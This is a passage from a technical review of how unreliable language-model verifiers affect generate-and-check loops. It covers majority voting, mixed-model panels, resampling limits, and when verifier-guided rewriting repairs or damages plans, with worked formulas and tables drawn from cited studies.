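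The table supports this explanation. More than half of GPT-5.4's gain came from the second call, but two pass-or-fail votes are no better on average than one, because they either agree or tie. Much of the 9.8-point gain therefore probably came from breaking ties between scores, so it is a poor guide to how much repeated calls would help a verifier that gives one verdict on each constraint.

MCJudgeBench better indicates how much voting could help with checking constraints. The small models it tested changed their labels most often between runs, and reasoning usually made changes more frequent, so voting has more room to help in those cases. Even then, some changes will replace a right verdict with a wrong one.

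An operator can test this by running the verifier a few times on plans with known faults. If it misses a fault in every run, more votes won't catch it. Disagreement between runs is only a weak sign of an error. In Lail and Markham's data, a wrong judgement had more variable scores than a right one about 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

### Voting on critiques of a plan

For formal plans, the main evidence comes from Bohnet and colleagues, who had Gemini 1.5 Pro check and revise its own plans. In one version, the model wrote five separate critiques of each plan and accepted or rejected it by majority vote. They also ran this check-and-revise loop with a validator serving as a perfect verifier.

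| Verifier in the loop | Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 22.3% |
| One critique | 85.5% | 35.2% |
| Majority of five critiques | 89.3% | 37.8% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.5% | 37.3% |

On ordinary Blocksworld, voting closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between one critique and a perfect verifier. On Mystery Blocksworld, one critique already came within about two points of a perfect verifier, so voting could add little. The gap was wider on ordinary Blocksworld problems with up to seven blocks, where voting raised the share of correct plans from 79.7% to 84.6%, while a perfect verifier reached 92.7% on a similar set.

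Two critiques did almost as well as five on these larger problems, at 84.5%. Bohnet and colleagues treated a tie as a rejection, so the model accepted a plan only if both critiques approved it. The success of this rule suggests that much of the benefit came from being stricter, which makes sense because the verifier's main error was accepting invalid plans.

Both versions roughly doubled the number of model calls. For 1,000 problems, the loop made about 6,300 calls with one critique, 12,200 with two and 14,000 with five. If each critique counts as one call, these totals imply an average of 3.2, 4.1 and 2.3 rounds per problem. The loop sent more plans back under the two-critique rule, as expected from a stricter rule, but it needed fewer rounds with five critiques than with one.

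### Would a panel of different models do better?

A panel of different models could correct errors that one model always makes. RuVerBench offers some evidence that this could work. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records.

Those overlaps are low but still higher than chance. If the overlap is the share of two models' combined errors that both make, independent errors would overlap by only about 4% on reports and 7% on coding records. The measured overlaps then imply a correlation of roughly 0.2 between the models' errors.

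A standard formula converts such a correlation into a number of *effective votes*. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0.2, three judges provide about as much information as two independent ones. This doesn't predict how accurate the majority will be.

Errors are more strongly correlated on other tasks. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three judges equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. On a general benchmark, the majority was right 93.3% of the time, compared with an average of 92% for the individual models. On a safety dataset, the majority was right 68% of the time, below the individual average of 71%.

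In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. On the main dataset, the panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. If the votes had been independent, the panel would have scored about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The panel beat its average member by more than four points, so it could be useful to someone without the labelled data needed to identify the best model.

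Some panels do outperform all their members. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, a panel of 21 versions of the judges outperformed each of them, although their votes were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. Errors were more correlated within a model family (0.53) than across families (0.34), so adding a different family helped more than adding another prompt for the same family. Frohn also cites Xue and colleagues, who found that a mix of five models graded short answers better than repeated votes from one model, though agreement with people remained modest.

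The results were less encouraging in the closest direct test on lists of criteria, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026). It compared three inexpensive language models with two *decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The judges marked essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers against written criteria. No jury of these judges was significantly more accurate than its best member.

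Although the decision models are designed differently from the language models, they tended to make the same mistakes. When one of them, Jev, was confidently wrong on a graded scale, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Most of these scales had several levels, and all the judges may have interpreted the criteria differently from the human raters, so the overlap could be smaller for clear pass-or-fail constraints. A panel looks most promising on RuVerBench, where errors overlap little, but Peng and colleagues didn't test one there.

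### What the extra verdicts cost

Sampling one model several times can be cheaper than asking a panel of that many different models. Lail and Markham requested eight outputs at once and paid for the input only once, so eight scores cost about five times as much as one. A mixed panel adds a separate input charge for each model, which matters for long coding records.

Mixing models can still save money if not every model is asked every time. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a *cascade*, in which Jev judges everything and a language model rechecks only the uncertain cases. On criteria for health advice, this matched the best language model at about 16% of its cost. Across all their tests with inexpensive language models, though, no cascade starting with Jev beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points.

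Choosing a better model or turning on reasoning may be a better use of money than voting. In Frohn's study, three votes from GPT-5.4 without reasoning reached a kappa of 0.714 and would cost about $9.66 per 1,000 criteria. One call with low reasoning reached 0.760 and cost $3.95, and one call to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached 0.794 and cost $3.88.

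## Can more attempts make up for a verifier that accepts bad answers?

Extra attempts make it more likely that the verifier will accept something, but they don't make an accepted candidate more likely to be valid. That takes a better verifier or a better *generator*, the model that writes the candidates. The reason is easiest to see in a loop where the generator writes a fresh candidate each time and the loop stops at the first one the verifier accepts. A loop that rewrites rejected candidates differs because each version depends on the last one and on the verifier's feedback.

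### How many accepted plans are valid

Suppose the travel company's planner writes 1,000 plans for one request, and 30% are valid. The verifier accepts 20% of invalid plans and rejects 10% of valid ones. It therefore accepts 270 of the 300 valid plans and 140 of the 700 invalid ones, so 66% of the 410 accepted plans are valid.

If *q* is the share of candidates that are valid, *a* the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate, then

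share of accepted candidates that are valid = *q*(1 − *r*) / (*q*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*)*a*)

As long as the three rates stay fixed, an accepted plan has a 66% chance of being valid whether it came from the first attempt or the fiftieth, because the formula doesn't include the number of attempts.

| Valid before checking (*q*) | False acceptance (*a*) | False rejection (*r*) | Valid among accepted |
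|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 10% | 66% |
| 5% | 20% | 10% | 19% |
| 30% | 2% | 10% | 95% |
| 5% | 2% | 10% | 70% |

Cutting false acceptances from 20% to 2% raises the first figure from 66% to 95%. Eliminating false rejections instead would raise it only to 68%.

The second row describes a harder request, for which the planner rarely writes a valid plan. The verifier is as good as before, but four out of five accepted plans are now invalid because fewer of the plans it checks are valid. An acceptance multiplies the odds that a plan is valid by (1 − *r*) / *a*, which is 4.5 here. Odds of 3 to 7 become almost 2 to 1, while odds of 1 to 19 become about 1 to 4.

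Real error rates can be higher than those in the example. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a language-model verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. At those rates, 52% of accepted candidates would be valid if *q* were 30%, and 12% if *q* were 5%.

Accuracy is again misleading, since a verifier that rejected every plan for the hard request would be 95% accurate. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) warns about this for research problems, where valid solutions are rare.

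### What extra attempts achieve

If the company allows up to *N* attempts, the loop may end without an accepted plan. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance that it ends with a valid one. Let *s* be the chance that the verifier accepts any given draw, which is the bottom half of the earlier formula. Then

chance of ending with a valid plan = share of accepted candidates that are valid × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ)

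With *a* at 20% and *r* at 10%, the loop produces these results:

| Attempts allowed | Valid plan, *q* = 30% | Invalid plan, *q* = 30% | Valid plan, *q* = 5% | Invalid plan, *q* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 14% | 5% | 19% |
| 3 | 52% | 27% | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 66% | 34% | 18% | 75% |

On the hard request, making ten attempts instead of one nearly quadruples the chance of a valid plan, but the customer then receives an invalid plan three times out of four. Whether ten attempts are better depends on how much harm an invalid plan does compared with no plan.

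False rejections matter most when there are few attempts, because there may be none left after a rejection. Iyengar studied an agent that fixes bugs in real software, where a language model scored each fix for correctness. When the agent made only one attempt, discarding fixes that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of bugs it resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%. Strict filtering became worthwhile when the agent had at least four attempts.

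More attempts can't help if the verifier rejects every valid answer to a task. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests checking programs written by language models, found this is common. In each condition of one experiment, between 68 and 75 of the 222 programs rejected every test case for their task, valid or not. Those programs caused more than 93% of all false rejections.

### How the length of the list changes both errors

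A verifier rejects more valid plans as the list of constraints grows. If it marks each satisfied constraint as violated 2% of the time and its errors are independent, it rejects 18% of valid plans when there are ten constraints.

The verifier accepts a plan with one violation only if it misses that violation and wrongly fails none of the other nine constraints. If it misses 20% of violations and wrongly fails 2% of satisfied constraints, the chance of this is 0.2 × 0.98⁹, or about 17%. For a plan with two violations, the chance falls to 0.2² × 0.98⁸, or about 3%. The false acceptance rate for whole plans therefore depends heavily on how many of the invalid plans have only one violation.

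With 30 constraints, the verifier rejects 45% of valid plans and accepts 11% of plans with one violation. It accepts fewer plans than it would with a shorter list, but it is no better at separating valid plans from those with one violation. For plans with one violation, the ratio (1 − *r*) / *a* is 0.98 / 0.2, or 4.9, whatever the length of the list.

Longer lists also make valid plans rarer. If the planner meets each constraint 95% of the time, independently of the others, the same verifier gives these results:

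| Constraints | Valid before checking | Valid plans rejected | Valid among accepted | Average attempts until one is accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 10% | 95% | 1.4 |
| 10 | 60% | 18% | 90% | 1.8 |
| 30 | 21% | 45% | 73% | 6.2 |

If the verifier's errors cluster, as they probably do, it will reject fewer valid plans than the table suggests.

### The resampling limit

The best-known study of this limit is *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024). It tested models on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of programming problems. Each problem comes with a few *unit tests*, short programs that run a piece of code on sample inputs and check the results, and extended versions of both sets add many more. The researchers used the original tests as the verifier and treated a solution as correct if it also passed the extended ones. Models wrote at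 least 200 solutions to each HumanEval problem and 50 to each MBPP problem.

Among solutions that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. For many of the weaker models, even unlimited attempts couldn't match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o. The study assumed that the original tests never failed a correct solution, so false rejections did not contribute to this result.

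Iyengar reanalysed the HumanEval data and found that wrong solutions from weak models passed the tests less often than wrong solutions from strong ones. The tests accepted about 1.5% of wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. The weak models' accepted solutions were still more often wrong, because so few of their solutions were correct to begin with. Both papers report a "false positive rate", but Stroebl and colleagues use the term for the share of accepted solutions that are wrong, while Iyengar uses it for the share of wrong solutions that the tests accept.

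Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making. They gave a correct solution a value of 1, no solution a value of 0, and a wrong solution a penalty of between 0 and 8. Even when making attempts carried no penalty, the best number was often below ten. With a penalty of 4 for a wrong solution, it was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison. If the penalty was high enough, it was best to make no attempt. But for Code Llama and some other models, wrong acceptances rose only slowly with more attempts, which made many more attempts worthwhile when the penalty was low.

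The optimum is a few attempts because tasks differ in difficulty. The loop finishes most easy tasks early, so later attempts are mostly spent on hard ones. For a single task with fixed rates, it would be best to keep trying until the verifier accepts a solution if accepted solutions are worth having on average, and otherwise not to try at all.

The paper's theoretical model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval illustrates this. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy and the generator solves them 87% of the time, while the other 42% are hard and it solves them 13% of the time. The tests accept a quarter of wrong solutions in both groups. By the formula, 96% of accepted solutions to easy tasks are correct, but only 37% of those to hard tasks are. The mix changes with each attempt:

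| Attempt on which the tests accept a solution | Correct among accepted |
|---|---|
| First | 84% |
| Second | 58% |
| Third | 42% |
| Fourth | 38% |

If accepting a wrong solution does *c* times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, an attempt is worthwhile only when more than *c* / (1 + *c*) of the solutions accepted on that attempt are correct. When the harm and benefit are equal, the threshold is 50%, so the loop should stop after two attempts. It should stop after one if the harm is twice the benefit, and it should not run at all if the harm is ten times the benefit.

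People checking accepted answers to maths problems found the same pattern. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), 28% of accepted answers were wrong when the first acceptance came on the second attempt. That rose to 35% when it took three or four attempts and 49% when it took five to eight. Two language models that rechecked the answers found far fewer errors. Of the answers that took five to eight attempts, one model judged only 24% to be wrong and the other only 13%.

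### Tests with language-model verifiers

Lu and colleagues ran this kind of loop with every pairing of 12 solvers and 12 verifiers, all language models. The solver wrote new answers until the verifier accepted one, up to ten attempts. If the verifier accepted none, the loop kept the last answer. In theory, the gain from unlimited attempts is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the solver's ordinary accuracy. The measured gains tracked this prediction, more closely after ten attempts than after three.

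Lu and colleagues found that a verifier from a different model family from the solver helped less when its own solutions resembled the solver's, because it accepted more wrong answers. Verification also helped more on logic puzzles and maths than on factual questions. A completed Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, but checking a fact usually requires knowing it.

Iyengar tested eight language-model judges on answers from Llama-3.1-70B. On MATH-500, a judge picked at random accepted 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones, so its acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was right by only 1.8. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

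Taking the majority of nine verdicts on each answer didn't help on MATH-500. It raised acceptance of right answers to 95.5% and of wrong ones to 53.4%, which slightly lowered the ratio between them. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the majority accepted more right answers and a quarter fewer wrong ones. With 64 attempts per question, majority voting raised the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 points.

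These GPQA results also show that average error rates can produce a misleading forecast. The judges' error rates varied with the difficulty of the question. A forecast based on their averages predicted a gain of 10 points, but one that used separate rates for each question predicted only 4.6. A travel company could make the same mistake by applying the formula to simple and complicated trips together.

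A numerical score can sometimes exceed the limit for pass-or-fail verdicts, because the loop can choose the highest-scoring candidate instead of any that passes. On MATH-500, choosing by a score that combined many verifiers gave the right answer 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for the judges' verdicts. On GPQA, the same score was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for single verdicts.

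A verifier's error rates also change with the task and the generator. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models as both generators and verifiers. Verifiers rejected a larger share of correct answers on hard problems, where there were already fewer correct answers to find. Wrong answers were harder to detect when they came from strong generators than from weak ones.

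This can help weak generators close some of the gap with stronger ones. When GPT-4o filtered 64 answers per problem from each of two Gemma 2 models, with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters, the accuracy gap between them shrank by 75.7%. The limit described by Stroebl and colleagues still applies, but how far a weak generator falls short depends on the verifier.

### Wrong approvals and blind spots

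A model that approves its own work can seem reliable just because most of the work is good. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) had five models translate 1,000 reasoning problems into logic programs. A solver ran each program, and the model then approved the result or revised the program.

| Model | Results approved | Wrong among approved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 989 | 5.1% |
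| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 982 | 8.8% |
| o4-mini | 958 | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 938 | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 667 | 37.3% |

The paper's "false-accept rate", in the last column, is the share of approvals that were wrong, not the share of wrong results that the model approved. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved 50 wrong results and ended only 11 problems without approving a result. Even if its final results for those 11 were all wrong, it approved at least 82% of its wrong final results. By the same calculation, DeepSeek V3 approved at least 43%. Gemini's approvals were more often correct largely because its programs were better. Without revisions, its accuracy averaged 83.7% across the benchmarks, compared with 31.5% for DeepSeek V3. These counts include only final verdicts from a loop with revisions, so they aren't estimates of *a* for a single check.

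*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measured *a* directly. A weaker model answered maths problems, a verifier judged the answers without seeing the solutions, and a stronger model replaced any answer that the verifier rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the false acceptance rate was 12% when the answering model had 0.5 billion parameters and 55% when it had 14 billion.

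Stronger verifiers accepted far fewer wrong answers. On harder problems, GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of wrong answers from a 7-billion-parameter generator, while GPT-4.1 accepted about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers although only 39% were wrong, which implies it also rejected about 15% of the right ones. By the formula, about 96% of the answers it accepted were right, compared with at most 79% for GPT-4o-mini. In a redraw loop, that improvement would justify a few extra attempts.

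Rajput and colleagues then repeatedly trained the cheap model on corrected versions of its rejected answers. This made the model worse, and the true error rate of the delivered answers ranged from 14% to 32% across the training rounds. The verifier's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3%, because the verifier missed the same kinds of mistakes when measuring quality as when accepting answers.

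They also predict that some errors would remain even if such training improved the model, because mistakes the verifier accepts never become training examples. In a simulation with simple classifiers, the error rate fell from 33% to 25% and then levelled off, while a perfect verifier brought it to zero. They couldn't test the prediction on real language models, because none of their training runs improved the generator. They did measure the gap between estimated and true error, though, and it means that the travel company can't find the mistakes its verifier misses by running the same verifier again. It needs someone to check a sample of the accepted plans independently.

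## When does repair guided by an unreliable verifier help or harm?

After the verifier rejects a plan, many loops have a model rewrite it using the verifier's objections instead of generating a new plan from scratch. Rewriting can fix an invalid plan, but it can also break a valid one that the verifier wrongly rejected. The loop helps if it fixes more plans than it breaks, which depends on both the verifier and the model that does the rewriting.

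### How a valid plan gets damaged

Suppose the travel company's planner moves the castle visit to 15:00, so the trip meets all five constraints. The verifier adds up the prices wrongly and rejects the trip as over budget. To save money, the planner swaps one restaurant for a cheaper one with no vegan main course. The verifier finds a vegan dish at the other restaurant, wrongly marks the vegan constraint as met, and accepts the trip. The log shows a rejected plan followed by an accepted one, as it would after a successful repair.

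Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, recorded the same sequence with a school maths problem about a charge for every ten minutes. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, correctly divided 150 by 10 to get 15 billing periods and a total of $75. Acting as the verifier, it then passed this answer only four times out of eight. The rewrite gave a total of $40, which the verifier passed six times out of eight.

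The researchers planted the error that caused the damage by changing "every 10 minutes" to "every 17 minutes" in the copy of the problem used for the rewrite, while the verifier kept the original. The case shows how the errors combine, but not how often they would in ordinary use.

### A model with four rates

Wu and colleagues describe such a loop with four probabilities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
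| *a* | False acceptance: the verifier passes an invalid plan |
| *r* | False rejection: the verifier fails a valid plan |
| *A* | Repair: a rewrite makes an invalid plan valid |
| *B* | Damage: a rewrite makes a valid plan invalid |

Let *Q* be the share of plans that are valid before a round, and *Q*′ the share afterwards. If the loop rewrites every plan, a valid plan stays valid with probability 1 − *B*, and an invalid one becomes valid with probability *A*. Therefore

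*Q*′ = *Q*(1 − *B*) + (1 − *Q*)*A*

The share of valid plans stops changing when the plans lost, *QB*, equal the plans gained, (1 − *Q*)*A*. This happens at *Q* = *A* / (*A* + *B*), which is 75% if *A* is 0.3 and *B* is 0.1. A planner that starts with 50% valid plans then improves towards 75%, while one that starts with 90% gets worse.

Most loops rewrite only the plans that the verifier rejects. A valid plan is then at risk only after a false rejection, so the chance of damage falls from *B* to *rB*. But an invalid plan gets a rewrite only if the verifier catches it, so the chance of repair also falls, from *A* to (1 − *a*)*A*:

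*Q*′ = *Q*(1 − *rB*) + (1 − *Q*)(1 − *a*)*A*

The table applies this formula to three loops that start with half of the plans valid and have a repair probability of 0.3. The last column assumes that rates are fixed, errors are independent, and each loop sets a plan aside once the verifier accepts it, continuing until no plans are left.

| False acceptance (*a*) | False rejection (*r*) | Damage (*B*) | Valid after one round | Valid when the loop has accepted every plan |
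|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 61.5% | 77% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 39.5% | 25% |

In the first loop, far more plans are repaired than broken, and almost all the plans that end up invalid are ones the verifier missed. In the second, the verifier catches so few invalid plans that the loop has little to repair. With the same *A* and *B*, rewriting every plan without checking any would leave 60% of them valid after one round, so the loop does worse with this verifier than with none. In the third, the verifier sends nearly every valid plan to be rewritten, and the rewrite breaks half of them.

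One round of rewriting helps only if (1 − *Q*)(1 − *a*)*A* is greater than *QrB*. A better planner makes this condition harder to meet, because it leaves fewer wrong plans to repair and more correct ones to damage.

### How acceptance can rise while validity falls

The share of plans that pass a check is *a* + *JQ*, where *Q* is the share of plans that are valid and *J* is the verifier's discrimination, 1 − *a* − *r*. If *J* is positive and the error rates *a* and *r* stay fixed, the pass rate can rise only when *Q* rises too. In Wu and colleagues' formula, a low positive *J* only reduces how much the pass rate rises with *Q*, although they suggest that a low *J* can remove the connection between the two.

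The pass rate can rise while validity falls if the verifier's error rates change. Suppose validity falls from 70% to 60% during a round, and the rewrites make the remaining errors harder to spot, so false acceptance rises from 20% to 50%. If false rejection stays at 10%, the pass rate rises from 69% to 74%.

The share of plans approved so far can suggest steady progress even as validity falls, because this running total can never decrease. This can happen even when the verifier's error rates are fixed. In the third loop in the table, the verifier accepts 15% of the plans on the first check and eventually accepts them all, while validity falls from 50% to 25%.

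In 55% of Wu and colleagues' 500 runs with the corrupted problem statements, a rewrite turned a correct answer into an incorrect one. The verifier then passed 24% of these damaged answers by majority vote.

### When should the loop stop?

If *b* is the probability that the current plan is valid, the expected gain from one more rewrite is (1 − *b*)*A* − *bB*. The gain is positive only while *b* is below the balance point, *A* / (*A* + *B*). Wu and colleagues therefore stop rewriting once *b* reaches that point.

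They estimate *b* from eight verdicts on each plan. Each pass multiplies the odds that the plan is valid by (1 − *r*) / *a*, and each fail multiplies them by *r* / (1 − *a*). In the test with corrupted problems, *a* was 0.364 and *r* was 0.177, so a pass multiplied the odds by 2.26 and a fail by 0.28. About 70% of first answers were correct. A first answer with four passes out of eight had a 27% chance of being correct, just below the balance point of 29%, so the rule would rewrite it. With five passes, the chance was 75%, and the rule would accept it.

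The probabilities *A* and *B* come from up to 300 pairs of labelled answers, each pair being an answer before and after a rewrite. The verifier's error rates come from its repeated verdicts alone, through a statistical method that looks for two groups of answers with different pass rates.

When that method can't be trusted, Wu and colleagues propose a simpler fallback that keeps the first answer unless a later one gets at least five more passes out of eight. The table compares both methods with never rewriting and with rewriting five times regardless of the verdicts. GSM8K, like MATH-500, is a set of maths problems, and the tool-use test measures whether a model calls software functions correctly.

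| Test | *A* | *B* | No rewriting | Five rewrites | Stopping rule | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.42 | 0.02 | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| GSM8K corrupted, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.32 | 0.79 | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| GSM8K corrupted, Llama 3 8B | 0.05 | 0.94 | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.02 | 0.62 | 79.8% | 15.0% | 79.8% | 79.6% |
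| Tool use, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.15 | 0.62 | 81.2% | 37.2% | 78.2% | 81.0% |

In the paper's headline result, the stopping rule beat five rewrites by 60.6 points on the corrupted GSM8K problems. That is a weak comparison, because leaving the first answers alone did nearly as well as the rule, and the 2.2-point difference could be due to chance. The rule's clearest benefit was on the ordinary GSM8K problems, where it gained 10.5 points over no rewriting. Five rewrites gained more, but an operator would have to know in advance that rewriting was safe.

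The rule failed badly with Llama 3 8B, which passed right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate (*J* was 0.03). Because of this, the statistical method estimated the false rejection rate at 0.077 when it was actually 0.609, and collecting more verdicts made the estimate worse. The rule therefore misidentified which answers were valid and kept rewriting good ones. The fallback avoided this failure because it doesn't require the error rates.

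Estimation errors can also help by accident. On the corrupted GSM8K problems, the rule did better with its estimated rates (72.2%) than with the true ones (69.4%). Its estimate of the false acceptance rate was about 0.19 too low, so it treated an even split of verdicts as good evidence that an answer was correct. It therefore rewrote fewer answers, which helped because rewriting was mostly harmful.

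Forced rewriting harmed answers even with a stronger verifier, because the loop rewrites every answer whatever the verdict. On GSM8K, with a specialised verifier whose *J* was 0.805, five rewrites cut validity from 72.7% to 9.7%. Even the stopping rule, using the true rates, reached only 66.3%, which is below the starting validity.

The high damage rates partly reflect the corrupted problems, since *B* was only 0.02 on ordinary GSM8K problems. But *B* was 0.62 on MATH-500, which Wu and colleagues don't list among the corrupted tests, so severe damage may also occur on uncorrupted problems.

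The method makes several assumptions that may not hold in a real loop. It treats repeated verdicts on the same plan as independent and gives every plan the same error rates, although some plans are harder to check than others. It considers only the next rewrite and counts each plan as either valid or invalid. It also needs verdicts that vary when the same plan is checked again. Wu and colleagues ran their language-model verifiers at temperature 0.7 and point out that repeating a check adds no information if the verdict is fixed. An operator who runs the verifier at temperature 0 would probably have to estimate its error rates from labelled plans instead.

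### Do repair and damage rates stay constant?

The formula for rewriting every plan appeared a year earlier in a different notation. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, studied models that answer a question and then answer it again after seeing their previous answer. The chance that a right answer stays right is their "confidence level", or 1 − *B*. The chance that a wrong answer becomes right is their "critique score", or *A*. Accuracy after *t* rounds is then

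*Q*ₜ = *U* − (1 − *A* − *B*)ᵗ(*U* − *Q*₀)

where *U* is the balance point, *A* / (*A* + *B*), and *Q*₀ is the accuracy of the first answers. With *A* at 0.3 and *B* at 0.1, the distance from the balance point shrinks by 40% each round. Accuracy therefore goes from 50% to 60%, 66% and 69.6%, and approaches 75%.

Accuracy approaches *U* in the long run, whatever its starting value. Yang and colleagues call *U* an upper bound, but it is one only when the first answers are less accurate than *U*. If *U* is 75% and 90% of the first answers are right, accuracy falls to 84%, then 80.4%, and keeps falling toward 75%.

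They tested the theory on eight models and eight datasets, including maths, coding and general knowledge. They estimated *A* and *B* from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, and the predictions closely matched the results. Their loop has no separate verifier, so the theory can't show how false acceptances and false rejections affect the outcome.

The rates changed much more in the experiments by Wu and colleagues. If the first-round rates had held, accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems would have been about 94% after five rewrites, but it was 87.5%. The chance of a successful repair fell from 41.5% in the first round to 3.2% in the fifth, probably because the easy errors had already been fixed. On the corrupted problems, accuracy would have settled at about 29% at the first-round rates, but it fell to 11.6%.

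If the rates are constant and add up to less than 1, accuracy moves steadily towards the balance point and can't rise and then fall. Wu and colleagues produced a rise and fall by changing the loop partway through. They cut the first answers short with a length limit, so early rewrites could complete them, and corrupted the problem statements from the third round onwards. Accuracy rose from 45% to 87% after two rewrites, then fell to 12% after six. Their stopping rule ended at 69.3%. It relies on first-round rates, which could not reflect the later change. An operator's loop might deteriorate just as unexpectedly if long feedback starts to cause errors in the planner's answers.

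### GPT-4 loops on formal problems

Stechly and colleagues measured GPT-4's error rates as a verifier and also ran complete loops on 100 problems of each type. GPT-4 proposed a solution, checked it, and tried again for up to 15 rounds, with all its earlier attempts and criticisms in the prompt. In other versions, a sound verifier replaced GPT-4's check. Its feedback was either only that the solution was wrong or also included the first error. The last two columns show a loop with no feedback, in which GPT-4 repeatedly answered the original prompt until the sound verifier accepted a solution.

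| Problem | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound verifier, pass or fail | Sound verifier, first error | Up to 15 fresh attempts | Up to 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 14% |

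Self-checking made the results worse on three of the four problems. The drop was only a few solutions out of 100 on Game of 24 and Mystery Blocksworld, but it was large on graph colouring. There, GPT-4 rejected almost every correct colouring, so the loop usually continued to a later answer, and the later answers were worse.

False rejections alone can't explain that fall. If GPT-4 had produced a fresh colouring each time, about 16% would have been correct in every round, and with the error rates measured earlier, the loop would have ended with roughly 13% correct, not 2%. The history of failed attempts and criticisms must therefore have made later answers worse, which is plausible given how often the criticisms cited edges that didn't exist. In the four-rate model, bad feedback lowered *A*, raised *B*, or both.

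Results on Blocksworld improved because GPT-4 was a better verifier there, but self-checking produced only about a third of the gain from a sound verifier that reported the first error.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that detailed feedback matters little, and that most of the benefit comes from making enough guesses and having a sound verifier choose among them. The results on three of the problems support this. Fresh attempts also use far fewer tokens, because the prompt doesn't grow with each round. But on Blocksworld, naming the first error gave 87% correct, compared with 60% for a bare rejection and 68% for 15 fresh attempts, so accurate feedback can help when the model can use it. Wherever Stechly and colleagues tried listing every error instead of only the first, scores were slightly lower.

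### The case for external verifiers

A sound and complete verifier has *a* = 0 and *r* = 0, so the formula for a loop that rewrites only rejected plans becomes *Q*′ = *Q* + (1 − *Q*)*A*. Validity can't fall, even if the rewrites are poor, because the loop never rewrites a valid plan. Any plan it accepts is valid.

*Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes the LLM-Modulo design and uses this guarantee as its main argument. In this design, a language model suggests plans, and several programs each check one aspect, such as timing or resources. A controller combines their objections into a new prompt, and the system returns a plan only after it passes every correctness check. Language models can also translate plans into the formats the programs need and help experts write the rules for a domain.

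They reject the common argument that models should be good verifiers because checking a solution is easier than finding one. Checking is easier for many algorithms, they say, but we can infer little from that about a model that answers by recalling similar text. Their broader claim that language models can't verify plans now looks too strong, given GPT-5's near-perfect verdicts on PlanBench, but those verdicts still aren't guaranteed to be correct.

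But a sound verifier can't supply good plans. In results cited by Kambhampati and colleagues, feedback from the validator VAL raised the share of correct plans to 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics, a delivery problem. In Mystery Blocksworld, the share reached only about 10% because the model rarely suggested a workable plan. On a travel-planning benchmark, their system increased the success rate about sixfold within ten rounds. The best earlier method with GPT-3.5 Turbo had succeeded on 0.7% of requests, so a sixfold increase would still leave most requests unsolved.

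### Why did self-checking work so much better for Bohnet and colleagues?

Bohnet and colleagues got much better results from a similar loop, in which self-checking raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's success on Blocksworld from 49.8% to as much as 89.3%.

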